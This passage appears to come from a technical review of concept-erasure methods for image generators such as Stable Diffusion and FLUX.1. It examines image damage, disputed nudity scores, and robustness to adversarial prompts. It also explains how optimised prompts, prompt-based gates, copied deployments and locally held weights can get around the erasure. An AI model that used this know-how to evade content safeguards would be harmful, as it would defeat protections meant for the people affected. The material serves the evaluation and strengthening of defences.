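CASteer's rule doesn't have this problem, because its shift is proportional to the activation's component along the steering direction. Yet Wu and colleagues use a strength β of 2 for RASteer on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 but 3 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. The same value also has very different side effects on the two newer generators. When they erased Van Gogh with a β of 3, the FID for Hokusai was 85 on SDXL and 243 on Stable Diffusion 2.1. An operator would therefore need to test each new generator on both the target and the concepts that should remain, even when the rule stays the same.

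The table lists the generators researchers have tried each method on and the work required to move it from one to another. "Single vector" is Li and colleagues' method.

| Method | Generators | Reused | Recomputed or retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASteer | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1; SDXL; SANA | Steering rule and cross-attention outputs | Vectors |
| RASteer | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1; SDXL | Steering rule and cross-attention outputs | Vectors; β |
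| SHIFT | FLUX.1 [schnell] and [dev]; Stable Diffusion 3.5 | [schnell]'s vectors on [dev] | Vectors, strengths and gate limit on Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
| Single vector | Stable Diffusion 3.5; FLUX.1 [dev] | Steering rule and block outputs | Vectors |
| SAeUron | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 | Procedure | SAEs and selected features |
| SAE for SDXL Turbo | SDXL Turbo | Existing SAE on its own generator | Selected features and multipliers |
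| SAEs for FLUX.1 | FLUX.1 [schnell] | Training method | SAEs; added normalisation |
| D-Scope | SANA-Sprint; Nitro-1-PixArt; SANA | SANA-Sprint's SAEs on SANA | Separate SAEs for Nitro-1-PixArt; strength for each edit |
| Concept Steerers | Stable Diffusion 1.4; SDXL-Turbo; FLUX.1 [dev] | Procedure | SAEs for each model's text encoders |
| SAEdit | FLUX.1; Stable Diffusion 3.5 | SAE on T5 and its edit directions | No retraining |

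## Why do these interventions damage images, and do the published scores hold up?

Erasing a concept takes an intervention strong enough to remove it from the picture. Cassano and colleagues examined how such interventions affect the rest of the picture when the method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Some of them had also developed SAEmnesia, so they were partly criticising their own work. They argue that SAE features detect concepts well but are poor controls for removing them. Removal takes large negative multipliers, which push activations outside the range that the generator normally produces. In their example, small multipliers failed to remove a horse completely, and large ones caused severe artefacts.

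### Activations that the generator never produces

During training, each layer learns to handle the activations that earlier layers produce. Training doesn't determine how a layer responds to an activation unlike these, called an out-of-distribution activation. Errors can also accumulate, because each denoising step starts from the latent the previous step produced.

In the blocks that Cassano and colleagues studied, activations usually have a length of around 100. Suppose a cat feature averages 2 on cats and has a value of 3 on some patch. SAeUron multiplies that value by γ times the average, so a γ of −20 changes it from 3 to −120. This moves the activation by 123, more than its original length.

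To measure the effect, Cassano and colleagues generated one image of each UnlearnCanvas object and recorded the activations of every patch where the SAE detected the object. They then repeated this with erasure switched on. For each method at its median multiplier, the table shows the percentage of individual values in the steered activations that fell outside the normal range, and the percentage of steered activations whose length fell outside it. The last column gives the percentage of images with visible artefacts.

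| Method | Numbers outside the range | Lengths outside the range | Images with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6 | 51.3 | 57.0 |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0 | 44.7 | 49.8 |
| G-SAE | 18.8 | 99.5 | 43.1 |
| SAE for SDXL Turbo | 83.7 | 100 | 61.0 |

An activation can have an abnormal length even if every number in it is within its normal range. The length combines more than a thousand numbers, whose variations largely average out, so normal lengths vary little. If every number is 20% further from zero than usual, each may still be within its normal range, but the length is also 20% greater than usual, which is abnormal. Some steered activations were about ten times the normal length.

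These measurements support the argument only loosely. G-SAE's images have the fewest artefacts, although nearly all its activations have abnormal lengths. The share of abnormal activations evidently doesn't determine how much they damage the images.

Cassano and colleagues tested only SAE-based methods. SHIFT rescales each activation to its original length, and CASteer's reflection also preserves length, so neither can produce the abnormal lengths in the table. But a vector of normal length can still point in a direction unlike any the next layer received during training.

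### How many images have artefacts?

Cassano and colleagues used Qwen2-VL, a model that can answer questions about images, to label each picture good or bad. The prompt defines a bad picture as one with a large blob that breaks from the surrounding style, an almost uniform colour, or a faint ghostly shape on a flat background. With no erasure, Qwen2-VL found such artefacts in 2% of 1,020 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1% of those from SDXL Turbo.

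The true artefact rates may be higher for the steered images. In a check with 18 people and 150 images, a majority saw artefacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images, while Qwen2-VL flagged 39.5% of them. Qwen2-VL overcounted artefacts in unmodified images, flagging 10% when the majority flagged none.

The damage varies widely between objects. Erasing birds with SAeUron left artefacts in 98.0% of images, compared with 31.4% for humans. The multiplier alone doesn't explain this, since the settings Cywiński and Deja published use −10 for birds and −20 for humans. The shift also depends on how active the selected features are. SAeUron largely fails to erase humans, so its features may detect them too weakly to damage the images much.

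Cassano and colleagues measured artefacts only for objects and nudity, yet they call the gap between detecting a concept and intervening on it "fundamental". SAeUron needs a multiplier of only −1 for styles. When Cywiński and Deja suppressed 49 of the benchmark's 50 styles at once, the classifiers still recognised the remaining style in 96.67% of images and the objects in 95.00%, so gentle suppression seems to leave most images usable. SAEParate usually erases objects with multipliers between −0.1 and −1, so it would be a good test of whether SAE steering has to damage images, but Cassano and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

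### Copying patches from the same image

Cassano and colleagues instead propose using the SAE only as a detector. At every denoising step, the software flags a patch if any feature selected for the concept exceeds its average over a validation set. It also flags the neighbouring patches. It then overwrites each flagged patch's activation with that of an unflagged patch chosen at random from the same image and step. A patch on a cat's head might receive the activation of a patch of carpet. If the software has flagged every patch, it uses random noise instead.

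This method has no multiplier to tune, while the other methods require testing six to nine values for each concept. The table shows unlearning accuracy (UA), in-domain and cross-domain retain accuracy (IRA and CRA), and the artefact rate for erasing objects from UnlearnCanvas, all in per cent.

| Method | UA | IRA | CRA | Images with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 57.0 |
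| SAeUron's SAE with patch replacement | 85.37 | 81.14 | 86.55 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia's SAE with patch replacement | 91.37 | 91.92 | 97.97 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE | 78.14 | 96.14 | 95.56 | 43.1 |
| G-SAE with patch replacement | 94.02 | 96.11 | 95.87 | 22.5 |
| SAE for SDXL Turbo | 13.92 | 85.55 | – | 61.0 |
| SDXL Turbo's SAE with patch replacement | 14.41 | 86.06 | – | 8.0 |

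Patch replacement greatly reduces artefacts with all four SAEs, though it doesn't consistently improve resistance to adversarial prompts. With G-SAE, it also erases far more than steering and raises the mean of UA, IRA and CRA to 95.33%, about a point above SalUn's. With the SAEs of SAeUron and SAEmnesia, it erases slightly less than steering.

Cassano and colleagues credit the higher CRA to the use of normal activations, but the treatment of unflagged patches may matter more. As they describe SAeUron and SAEmnesia, steering also replaces those patches with imperfect reconstructions, while patch replacement leaves them untouched. The adapted version of G-SAE that they tested also leaves them untouched, and patch replacement barely changed its CRA.

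A test with random noise raises a similar doubt. In a version of the method that used SAEmnesia's SAE and did not flag neighbouring patches, filling the flagged patches with noise gave a mean score of 89.86%, compared with 90.95% for copied patches. The score was only slightly lower, even though the generator wouldn't normally compute noise at that point. Cassano and colleagues don't report an artefact rate for the noise version, which would show directly whether normal activations produce cleaner images.

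The paper compares the copied activations with those of all patches and finds that the distributions match closely. This is almost inevitable, because the copies are a random sample of the image's own patches. A copy can still end up in an abnormal position, such as a piece of sky in the middle of a sofa.

Cassano and colleagues also tried copying the nearest unflagged patch, but UA fell from 77.84% to 59.51%. The patches around a cat probably carry some information about it, which would also explain why flagging neighbouring patches raises UA. When the software flags only the patches where SAeUron's features are active, UA is 49.12%, compared with 85.37% when it flags their neighbours too. Flagging the neighbours also lowers CRA from 97.95% to 86.55%, so it erases more of the target but does more damage to styles.

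In a second study, 26 people compared SAEmnesia's images with those from patch replacement on the same SAE, making 1,183 judgements on 47 pairs. They preferred one image in 927 of these judgements, and 95.5% of those preferences were for patch replacement. The margin is convincing, although the 95% confidence interval of 93.9% to 96.6% seems too narrow because the judgements all concern the same 47 pairs. But in 231 judgements, almost a fifth of the total, people rated both images bad, and in only 25 did they rate both good.

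Patch replacement hardly helps with some objects. For SAeUron, it reduces the artefact rate from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds and from 74.5% to 5.9% for bears, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs. With 51 images per object, that is two fewer damaged pictures of dogs. The rate for humans stays at 31.4%. Cassano and colleagues attribute similar differences with SAEmnesia to how well the SAE detects each object, and patch replacement depends completely on that detection. If the features miss part of a person, that part stays in the picture, and if they activate on most of the picture, few clean patches remain to copy.

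### When a ruined image counts as a success

UA also counts ruined images as successes, so an operator should read it alongside the artefact rate. With SAEmnesia, UA is 94.65%, but 49.8% of the images have artefacts. If both figures describe the same images, at least 44% are damaged but still count as successful erasures, and at most 50.2% lack both the target and visible damage. The table gives the lowest and highest possible percentage of such clean erasures for each method.

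| SAE | Steering | Patch replacement |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 30.2–43.0 | 69.1–83.7 |
| SAEmnesia | 44.9–50.2 | 75.9–84.5 |
| G-SAE | 35.0–56.9 | 71.5–77.5 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0–13.9 | 6.4–14.4 |

By this measure, patch replacement does far better than steering on Stable Diffusion 1.5, even where its UA is lower. It still fails to produce a clean erasure in at least 15% of cases with every one of these SAEs.

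Steering can damage an image without erasing the target. In SDXL Turbo, it damaged 61% of the images, and the classifier still recognised the target in 86%, so at least 47% had both an artefact and a recognisable target.

Cassano and colleagues propose a score called the Global Average, which is the mean of UA, IRA, CRA and the share of images without artefacts. Patch replacement raises it from 81.18% to 91.44% for SAemnesia and from 72.47% to 84.19% for SAeUron. But a generator with no erasure would score about 74%, because its UA would be near zero and the other three values near 100. That is higher than SAeUron's score without patch replacement, so the Global Average is a poor guide for someone who has to remove a concept.

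Nudity counts have the same weakness as UA, because a body-part detector finds nothing in a grey smear. When SAEmnesia suppressed one nudity feature, 47 detections remained on the I2P prompts, but Qwen2-VL found artefacts in 98% of the images. Patch replacement reduced the detections to 27 and the artefact rate to 39.7%. It also reduced detections from 9 to 7 when two features were selected, but raised them slightly, from 18 to 21, with SAeUron's SAE.

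The usual quality scores don't reflect this damage. With nudity erased, SAEmnesia has an FID of 14.72, close to the unmodified generator's 14.04, and a CLIP score of 30.98, compared with 31.34. Both scores come from COCO captions of everyday scenes, where the nudity features should rarely be active. An operator who checks only these scores wouldn't notice that prompts that trigger the erasure mostly produce damaged images.

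### Eighteen nudity detections or 372?

SAeUron's nudity results are also uncertain because it erased much less in a rerun. Cywiński and Deja report that SAeUron reduced detections of exposed body parts from 743 with no erasure to 18. In the rerun by Wu and colleagues, it reduced them from 612 to 372. Both tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, the I2P prompts and the NudeNet detector.

Cassano and colleagues' table also gives 18, but this isn't a second measurement. Their row matches Cywiński and Deja's published row in every body-part category and in both FID and CLIP score.

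| Method | Cywiński and Deja's table | Wu and colleagues' rerun |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 743 | 612 |
| ESD, variant x | 315 | 274 |
| ESD, variant u | 123 | 113 |
| UCE | 182 | 130 |
| MACE | 111 | 100 |
| SAeUron | 18 | 372 |

The detection threshold is unlikely to explain the conflict. Cywiński and Deja count only detections with a confidence of at least 0.6, and Wu and colleagues don't specify their threshold. A lower threshold in the rerun would have raised all the counts, but the counts for the other methods and the unmodified generator are 8% to 29% lower. Only SAeUron's count is higher, by a factor of about 20, so the cause must be something specific to SAeUron.

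One possibility is that Wu and colleagues used a different SAE from the one Cywiński and Deja trained for nudity. Cywiński and Deja trained that SAE on activations from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 30,000 COCO captions and the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman", at the same U-Net block they used for objects. Their UnlearnCanvas SAEs would be a poor substitute because they were trained on a different version of the generator and on prompts about other things. Wu and colleagues write that they ran every baseline from official code or released weights at default settings, but they don't specify in their implementation details which SAE, block, features or multiplier they used for SAeUron.

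Their results for artists suggest that SAeUron wasn't working as intended in the rerun. Pictures in Van Gogh's style changed by nearly the same amount whether SAeUron targeted Van Gogh (FID 112), Picasso (111) or Rembrandt (110). Most of the change therefore seems to come from simply passing activations through an SAE, and very little from suppressing a particular artist's features. If the nudity test had the same problem, SAeUron would have altered the pictures without removing much nudity.

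Cassano and colleagues' patch replacement left 21 detections with SAeUron's SAE, which offers some indirect support for the lower count of 18. The result suggests that the nudity features can locate the relevant patches when the setup is right, but it doesn't confirm that suppressing those features leaves only 18 detections.

Implementations of SAeUron can also differ considerably. The Eval-Learn toolkit, for example, uses a multiplier of −20 by default. For concepts other than nudity, it generates 20 images and selects the features with the highest average activity at one denoising step. Unlike SAeUron's score, this method doesn't compare activity on those images with activity on images that lack the concept, so it could select features that are active on all images. Wu and colleagues used the official code, and nothing suggests that they relied on this toolkit.

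The published details aren't enough to determine the cause. A mismatched SAE or unsuitable settings seem more likely than a difference in the detector. Until someone repeats the test with every setting specified, 18 is best treated as the developers' own result under settings they chose for nudity, and 372 as a warning about what the method may do with its defaults.

### The same dispute over language models

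Language model researchers had already found SAEs disappointing for steering. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares SAEs with simpler ways to detect concepts in a language model and to steer it. According to Cassano and colleagues' summary, SAEs did significantly worse than even basic methods, and far worse than prompting or fine-tuning. Methods that learn their features from labels beat SAEs, which are trained without labels, at both detection and steering.

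Cassano and colleagues also cite AxBench as evidence that SAEs "excel at detection", but this is hard to reconcile with that summary. Their own results fit the summary better. Patch replacement uses the SAE only for detection, and its mean score is 84.35% with SAeUron's unlabelled SAE, compared with 93.45% and 95.33% with the two labelled SAEs.

Two other studies may help explain why steering damages images. O'Brien and colleagues edited SAE features to control when a language model refuses a request. The model's safety scores improved, but it got worse at unrelated tasks whichever features they edited. Mayne and colleagues found that useful steering vectors need negative amounts of some features, which SAEs cannot represent. The multipliers in SAeUron and SAEmnesia give the decoder such negative values.

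A more favourable result comes from image classification. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, used an SAE to steer CLIP as it sorted pictures into categories. Their method amplifies all the features that are active for an image and adds the resulting change to the original activation x. Before rescaling, the result is

x′ = x + α(x − b) − αe

where b is the SAE's learned offset, close to the average activation, e is the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and α sets the strength. The method then rescales x′ to the length of x, and an optional gate switches the steering off when e is too large. Accuracy rose by up to 4.12 percentage points. Replacing x with the SAE's reconstruction mostly lowered accuracy, by 17 to 26 points on one dataset with the smaller of two CLIP models. This agrees with the image-generation results, where passing everything through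 the SAE also seems to do harm.

However, the gain is a poor measure of how useful individual features are. With a perfect SAE, e would be zero, and the formula would only move each activation further from the average, which doesn't require an SAE. Chatzoudis and colleagues also tried favouring the features that an image shares with similar images of the same category. When they used the correct labels for those images, accuracy rose by up to 21.44 points. A baseline called CLIP Steering, apparently the same procedure without the SAE, gained 20.16 points in the same test and did better than the SAE version on another dataset.

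Amplifying what is already in a picture is also easier than removing it. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the features most important for reconstructing an activation need not be the most useful ones for a task. This mismatch could be one reason why deleting SAeUron's selected features usually leaves the object in the picture, so the method has to push them far below zero.

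## Do adversarial prompts bring the erased concept back?

A generator that no longer draws nudity for ordinary prompts may still draw it for a user who tries to get around the erasure. Researchers measure this risk with adversarial prompts, which are worded to make a generator draw what it shouldn't.

Researchers test erasure either with a fixed set of adversarial prompts written to attack other models, or by optimising each prompt against the defended generator with the erasure switched on. A fixed set shows whether the defence stops attacks that worked on those models, but a defence can pass simply because its generator processes text differently from the one the prompts were written for. Only optimised prompts account for a real attacker, who will try another prompt if the first fails, so they are a much more demanding test.

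### The same prompts before and after optimisation

In the published version of SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja report both kinds of result for nudity. They used UnlearnDiffAtk, a benchmark that starts from 143 prompts that make unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce nudity. It runs these prompts unchanged on the defended generator, then optimises each one against it. The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced nudity with some of the methods they compared:

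| Method | Unchanged prompts | Optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SPM | 54.93 | 91.55 |
| SAFREE | 26.06 | 85.59 |
| UCE | 21.83 | 79.58 |
| ESD | 20.42 | 76.05 |
| RECE | 13.38 | 75.42 |
| MACE | 9.10 | 74.57 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.75 | 21.13 |
| SalUn | 1.41 | 11.27 |
| EDiff | 0.00 | 2.11 |
| SAeUron | 0.00 | 1.40 |

MACE blocks nine out of ten unchanged prompts but only about a quarter of the optimised ones. RECE does no better, despite its repeated edits. Both methods would look fairly safe if tested only on unchanged prompts.

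SAeUron had the best result in the comparison, blocking all but two of the 143 adversarial prompts (1.40%). EDiff, which fine-tunes the weights, blocked all but about three, so a defence doesn't have to work on activations to withstand this attack.

SAeUron's figure warrants some caution. It comes from the method's developers, and when Wu and colleagues reran SAeUron on I2P, they found far more nudity than the developers had reported. Ruined images would also count as successes for SAeUron here. A low attack success rate can also mean that the attack searched poorly. UnlearnDiffAtk searches by following gradients, and SAeUron's on-off rules may give such a search little guidance. Cywiński and Deja ran the attack for 40 rounds, and a longer or better search might find prompts that this one missed.

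### From a minimal drop to a large one

In SAeUron's first preprint, Cywiński and Deja report a "minimal" drop in unlearning accuracy (UA) under UnlearnDiffAtk and much larger drops for rival methods. They conclude that the rival methods mostly mask concepts, whereas SAeUron removes them by filtering activations.

The preprint doesn't specify whether this test concerned styles or objects. It was almost certainly styles, because the published version adds a separate test for objects, in which UA "drops significantly under attack". The claim of a minimal drop therefore doesn't extend to objects, which SAeUron also erases less reliably without an attack.

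Two papers from 2026 give figures for objects. *SAEmnesia* compares its method with SAeUron, and Cassano and colleagues add patch replacement, which uses the sparse autoencoder (SAE) only to find the object and then copies other patches over it. Both papers use UnlearnDiffAtk with the same 40 rounds. *SAEmnesia* also uses Ring-A-Bell, which prepares its prompts without access to the defended generator. The table gives UA in per cent:

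| Method | Test | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Optimised | 83.7 | 34.2 |
| SAeUron's SAE with patch replacement | Optimised | 84.6 | 28.3 |
| SAEmnesia | Optimised | 97.6 | 57.5 |
| SAEmnesia's SAE with patch replacement | Optimised | 91.1 | 56.2 |
| SAeUron | Prepared | 82.0 | 79.5 |
| SAEmnesia | Prepared | 97.5 | 97.0 |

Prepared prompts cost the two steering methods 2.5 points and half a point. Optimised prompts cost them 49.5 and 40.1 points.

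*SAEmnesia* presents the Ring-A-Bell result as confirmation that its method also resists attacks that lack full access to the model. But the comparison doesn't include a score for the undefended generator on the same prompts. If many of those prompts wouldn't produce the object even without a defence, a UA of 97% is weak evidence that the defence works. This is a real possibility, because the original Ring-A-Bell benchmark targets unsafe content and artists' styles, and the Turin group had to prepare new prompts for objects.

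SAEmnesia does outperform SAeUron on the optimised test. The Turin group hypothesises that training with labels ties each concept more firmly to its feature, which makes the link harder to disrupt. Image damage, which can stop a classifier from recognising anything in a picture, seems unlikely to explain the result. Patch replacement causes far fewer artefacts on ordinary prompts, yet UA after the attack is nearly the same with it (56.2%) as without it (57.5%).

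Cassano and colleagues judge robustness by how many points UA falls under attack. By this measure, patch replacement improves on SAEmnesia, since UA falls 34.9 points instead of 40.1. But the measure is misleading, because a method that erased nothing would have no UA to lose and would get a perfect score. Patch replacement starts with a lower UA than SAEmnesia and ends with a slightly lower one, so it gives an operator no extra protection. With SAeUron's SAE, patch replacement has both a larger drop and a lower final UA than steering.

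### Does the object really come back?

A UA of 34.2% seems to mean that the attack restored the object in about two thirds of cases, but Cywiński and Deja dispute this. After SAeUron erases an object, the image often contains nothing identifiable, but the benchmark's classifier must still assign it one of its labels. UnlearnDiffAtk checks the classifier's top label in every round, so an attack can succeed because that label happens to be the erased object.

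A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that the classifier picks one of the 20 objects at random each time. The chance that it names the erased object at least once in 40 rounds is

1 − (19/20)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

An attack that never restored any erased concept would then lower UA to about 13%, well below the scores in the table. The classifier's actual guesses are neither uniform nor independent, since successive rounds probably produce similar images, so one can't correct for chance by subtracting 87 points. But chance alone could account for much of the drop. To correct for it, researchers could give each prompt 40 random changes and count how often the classifier labels an image as the erased object.

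Cywiński and Deja conclude from other evidence that the attack rarely brings the erased object back. The average CLIP score between each image and the object's name rose only from 0.2329 before the attack to 0.2403 after a successful one. They also show examples for buildings, flames, trees and statues in which the object is still missing after the attack.

The scores don't fully establish whether adversarial prompts bring the erased object back. Cywiński and Deja give no score for pictures that contain the object, so it is hard to tell how small a rise of 0.0074 is. An average can also hide a minority of real failures. If a picture with the object scored 0.07 higher than one without it, restoring the object in about one case out of ten would produce the same rise.

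The nudity results are consistent with Cywiński and Deja's explanation, because NudeNet can return no detections, and SAeUron almost always withstood the attack on nudity. But nudity differs from the objects in other ways too. Before any attack, SAeUron blocked all the nudity prompts but missed about one object in six. The true rate of recovery under this particular attack is therefore probably lower than the object scores suggest.

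### Prepared prompts on FLUX.1

Li and colleagues tested their single-vector method on FLUX.1 [dev] with four existing sets of nudity prompts. Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and P4D contain adversarial prompts, while the prompts in I2P were not written to defeat a defence. The table gives NudeNet scores (lower is better), and its first column repeats the scores from the main experiment, which used ordinary nudity prompts written by GPT-4o.

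| Method | Ordinary prompts | Ring-A-Bell | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.359 | 0.435 | 0.148 | 0.075 | 0.238 |
| Negative prompting | 0.364 | 0.461 | 0.160 | 0.117 | 0.229 |
| UCE | 0.167 | 0.415 | 0.147 | 0.086 | 0.187 |
| CA | 0.044 | 0.212 | 0.104 | 0.020 | 0.130 |
| ESD | 0.239 | 0.127 | 0.065 | 0.021 | 0.071 |
| Single vector | 0.023 | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

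The single vector has the lowest score on every set. On Ring-A-Bell it lowers the score by 87%, compared with 71% for ESD. But on MMA-Diffusion, the scores for the single vector, CA and ESD are too close to rank with confidence.

Fixed sets of adversarial prompts can still expose weaknesses that don't show up on ordinary prompts. UCE more than halves the score on ordinary prompts but lowers it by only about 5% on Ring-A-Bell. CA is nearly as good as the single vector on ordinary prompts but much worse on Ring-A-Bell and P4D.

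But even without any defence, FLUX.1 produces less nudity on three of the four sets (I2P, MMA-Diffusion and P4D) than on the ordinary prompts. Many of the adversarial prompts evidently don't work on it, probably because they were developed against generators with different text encoders. The score on MMA-Diffusion is only 0.075 before any erasure, which leaves little for a defence to reduce.

Li and colleagues describe their method as strongly robust to adversarial attacks, but they do not test it with prompts optimised against FLUX.1 while the vector is switched on. Such a test matters because MACE looked safe until the prompts were optimised. The results support the narrower claim that the method stops existing prompts better than the alternatives do.

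Cassano and colleagues test patch replacement against optimised prompts using the SAEs from SAeUron and SAEmnesia, but not G-SAE, which gives their method its best scores on UnlearnCanvas. The adversarial tests in both 2026 papers cover only objects, so they do not show whether labelled training makes the erasure of styles or nudity more robust.

### Why watching activations could help

UCE changes the keys and values that particular phrases produce, so a prompt that reaches the same content through different text vectors may avoid the change. SAeUron checks the activations in a U-Net block while the image forms. If the cat features are active, it doesn't matter which words activated them. In principle, an attacker has to find a prompt that changes how the generator represents the cat in that block, which is harder than finding another way to ask for a cat.

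CASteer works in a similar way, and it removed Mickey Mouse much more often than SPM when prompts described him without naming him. This result supports the principle but doesn't show how far it holds, because the prompts came from a fixed set and weren't optimised to attack CASteer.

The argument also assumes that the concept must pass through the monitored layer in a form the method can detect. SAeUron monitors only one block, and deleting an object's features there usually leaves the object in the picture. An optimised prompt may make more use of whatever other route the concept takes. Methods that act on many layers, such as CASteer and the single vector, should leave fewer such routes open.

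Even in the monitored block, the selected features may not respond. SAeUron and SAEmnesia change a feature only when it exceeds its average value, so they don't block a prompt that produces a cat without pushing those features above their averages. Patch replacement depends on the same signal. Cassano and colleagues tried flagging a wider border around each detected patch, but this barely changed the result. UA after the attack was 28.8% with SAeUron's SAE and 54.6% with SAEmnesia's, compared with 28.3% and 56.2% for the narrower border. This would happen if the features often failed to respond at all, because a wider border has no effect where no patch was flagged.

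### Gates and text encoders as weak points

Some methods decide from the prompt whether to intervene, which gives an attacker a simpler target. SHIFT weakens or switches off its steering when the prompt's CLIP embedding is unlike that of the concept's name, and it worked less well on I2P prompts that didn't mention nudity explicitly. FLUX.1 also encodes the prompt with T5, so a prompt could in principle convey the concept through T5 while its CLIP embedding remains unlike that of the concept's name.

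ItD, the text-encoder method of Tian and colleagues, intervenes only if suppressing the concept's features changes the text embedding enough. If a prompt produced an erased celebrity's face without activating the selected features, the change would be small and ItD would leave the embedding unchanged.

Tian and colleagues describe ItD as robust to prompts "designed to circumvent content filters". But content filters use different signals from ItD's gate, so robustness to these prompts is not evidence that the gate would withstand prompts optimised against it.

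Li and colleagues apply their single vector without a gate, so an attacker can't switch it off and has to overcome the shift instead. This may help explain its good results on the prepared sets. An operator who chooses a stricter gate to protect ordinary images may therefore make the erasure easier to evade. Running the same optimised attack with and without the gate would show the size of this effect.

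Researchers disagree about whether the text encoder is a good place for a defence. Tian and colleagues chose it partly because earlier work had found that unlearning there gave the best robustness. *SAEmnesia* argues that methods confined to the text encoder may do badly against attacks that exploit deeper parts of the model, but its adversarial tests don't include any of these methods.

Neither view fits the nudity results well. AdvUnlearn, which fine-tunes the text encoder, let through 21.13% of the optimised prompts, far fewer than most methods that edit the U-Net but more than SalUn or EDiff. SAFREE, which works mainly on the prompt's embedding, let through 85.59%. AdvUnlearn is trained to withstand adversarial prompts, which probably matters more than where it acts. ItD's SAE has no such training, so working in the text encoder won't by itself make it as robust as AdvUnlearn.

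Everything an attacker writes has to pass through the text encoder, which gives a defence there one advantage against adversarial prompts. But the defence still has to detect the concept in an unfamiliar form. Kim and Ghadiyaram's Concept Steerers, which also acts on the text encoder, had trouble even with a prepared set of prompts for violence.

### Access to the defended generator

UnlearnDiffAtk assumes that the attacker can run the defended generator and inspect its internal computations. Users of a hosted service can't do this, so tests with optimised prompts may overstate what they could achieve. However, Stable Diffusion's weights and SAeUron's autoencoders are both public. If a company deployed them unchanged, an outsider could build a copy of the defended system, optimise prompts against it and then send them to the service. Keeping the SAE or steering vectors private would make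 such a copy less accurate, though the attack might still transfer.

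## What happens when users hold the weights themselves?

Someone who runs the generator on their own computer can remove the erasure instead of searching for a prompt that gets past it. SAeUron, CASteer and SHIFT leave the original weights file unchanged, so it still contains everything the generator needs to draw the concept. They erase the concept using separate code and stored data. SAeUron adds an autoencoder between two blocks of the U-Net, and SHIFT adds 243 MB of data per concept, about three quarters of it for the classifiers. Without these additions, the generator behaves as it did before. Konovalova and colleagues, who intend SHIFT for hosted inference, acknowledge that it "does not remove the concept from the model weights".

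If the original weights are already public, as with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 [dev], weight editing doesn't solve the problem either, because people can keep using the copies they have downloaded. The choice of method matters more to a developer who hasn't released a model yet and wants the first public copy to lack a concept. That developer would want the erasure to be part of the weights file, which is possible for the simplest kind of steering.

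### Folding a projection into a layer

A linear layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W and adds an offset b, so its output is c = Wa + b. Without its gate, CASteer replaces c with (I − βffᵀ)c, where f is the steering direction, with length one, and β is the strength. Substituting the layer's formula for c gives

(I − βffᵀ)(Wa + b) = W′a + b′

W′ = W − βf(fᵀW)

b′ = b − βf(fᵀb)

This is another linear layer of the same size, with different numbers. Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), b is (1, 2) and the input is (1, 1). The output is (4, 5). With f = (1, 0) and β = 2, steering changes it to (−4, 5). The altered layer has the rows (−2, −1) and (0, 3) and the offset (−1, 2), and it produces (−4, 5) with no extra code.

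A fixed shift is even easier to fold into the weights when the layer has an offset b, since c − αv = Wa + (b − αv). *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), a paper on language models, says that a fixed shift can't be folded into the weights, but this is true only of layers without an offset.

Both calculations assume the edit is the same every time the layer runs. The layer uses one matrix for all denoising steps and token positions, so the matrix can't apply a different direction at each. The calculations therefore don't work for CASteer as tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses a different direction at each step, or for SHIFT, which uses a separate vector for each of 512 token positions.

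Li and colleagues use the same vector at every step and position, but they add it to the output of a whole transformer block. In FLUX.1, a block multiplies its updates by numbers computed from the timestep and the pooled prompt vector, then adds the scaled updates to the text stream. If a developer put the vector into the offset of the block's last layer, the block would scale it too, so the shift would vary with the step and the prompt. Keeping the shift constant would require a parameter that the standard architecture doesn't have.

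The folded projection has the same form as a very small fine-tuning update. LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique, learns a correction to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the smallest possible LoRA update adds one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the input. The folded projection does this with f as the direction. But the amount is linear in the input, so it can't stay at zero for one group of activations and rise for another, as a gate requires.

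### Why a gate doesn't fit into the matrix

A linear layer, with or without an offset, maps the midpoint of two inputs to the midpoint of their outputs. CASteer's gate breaks this property. Suppose a layer can produce the activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4), with f = (1, 0) and β = 2 again. The gated rule changes (3, 4) to (−3, 4) and leaves (−3, 4) as it is, so the midpoint of the two results is (−3, 4). But the midpoint of the original activations is (0, 4), which the gated rule leaves unchanged because it has no component along f. No choice of W′ and b′ can therefore reproduce the gated rule. RASteer uses the same gate, so it can't be folded into the weights either.

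SAeUron has two switches of this kind. TopK keeps only the 32 strongest features, and a selected feature is then suppressed only if it exceeds its threshold. As long as the same features are active and above their thresholds, the edit is linear. A different set of active features gives a different linear map, and a dictionary of 20,480 features allows far too many sets for one matrix to represent. In SHIFT, the strength depends on the whole prompt and on the average of all text tokens, and the final rescaling to the original length isn't linear either.

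A developer could put the gate into the model file as an extra module, since a network with a single ReLU unit can compute CASteer's gated shift. But the standard code for the architecture wouldn't run that module, so users could leave it out as easily as any other steering code. The developer could also fine-tune the weights to make the plain model match the steered one, much as ESD trains a model to match guided predictions. This would be ordinary weight editing with a steered model as the teacher, and the match would only be approximate.

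### A folded version of CASteer

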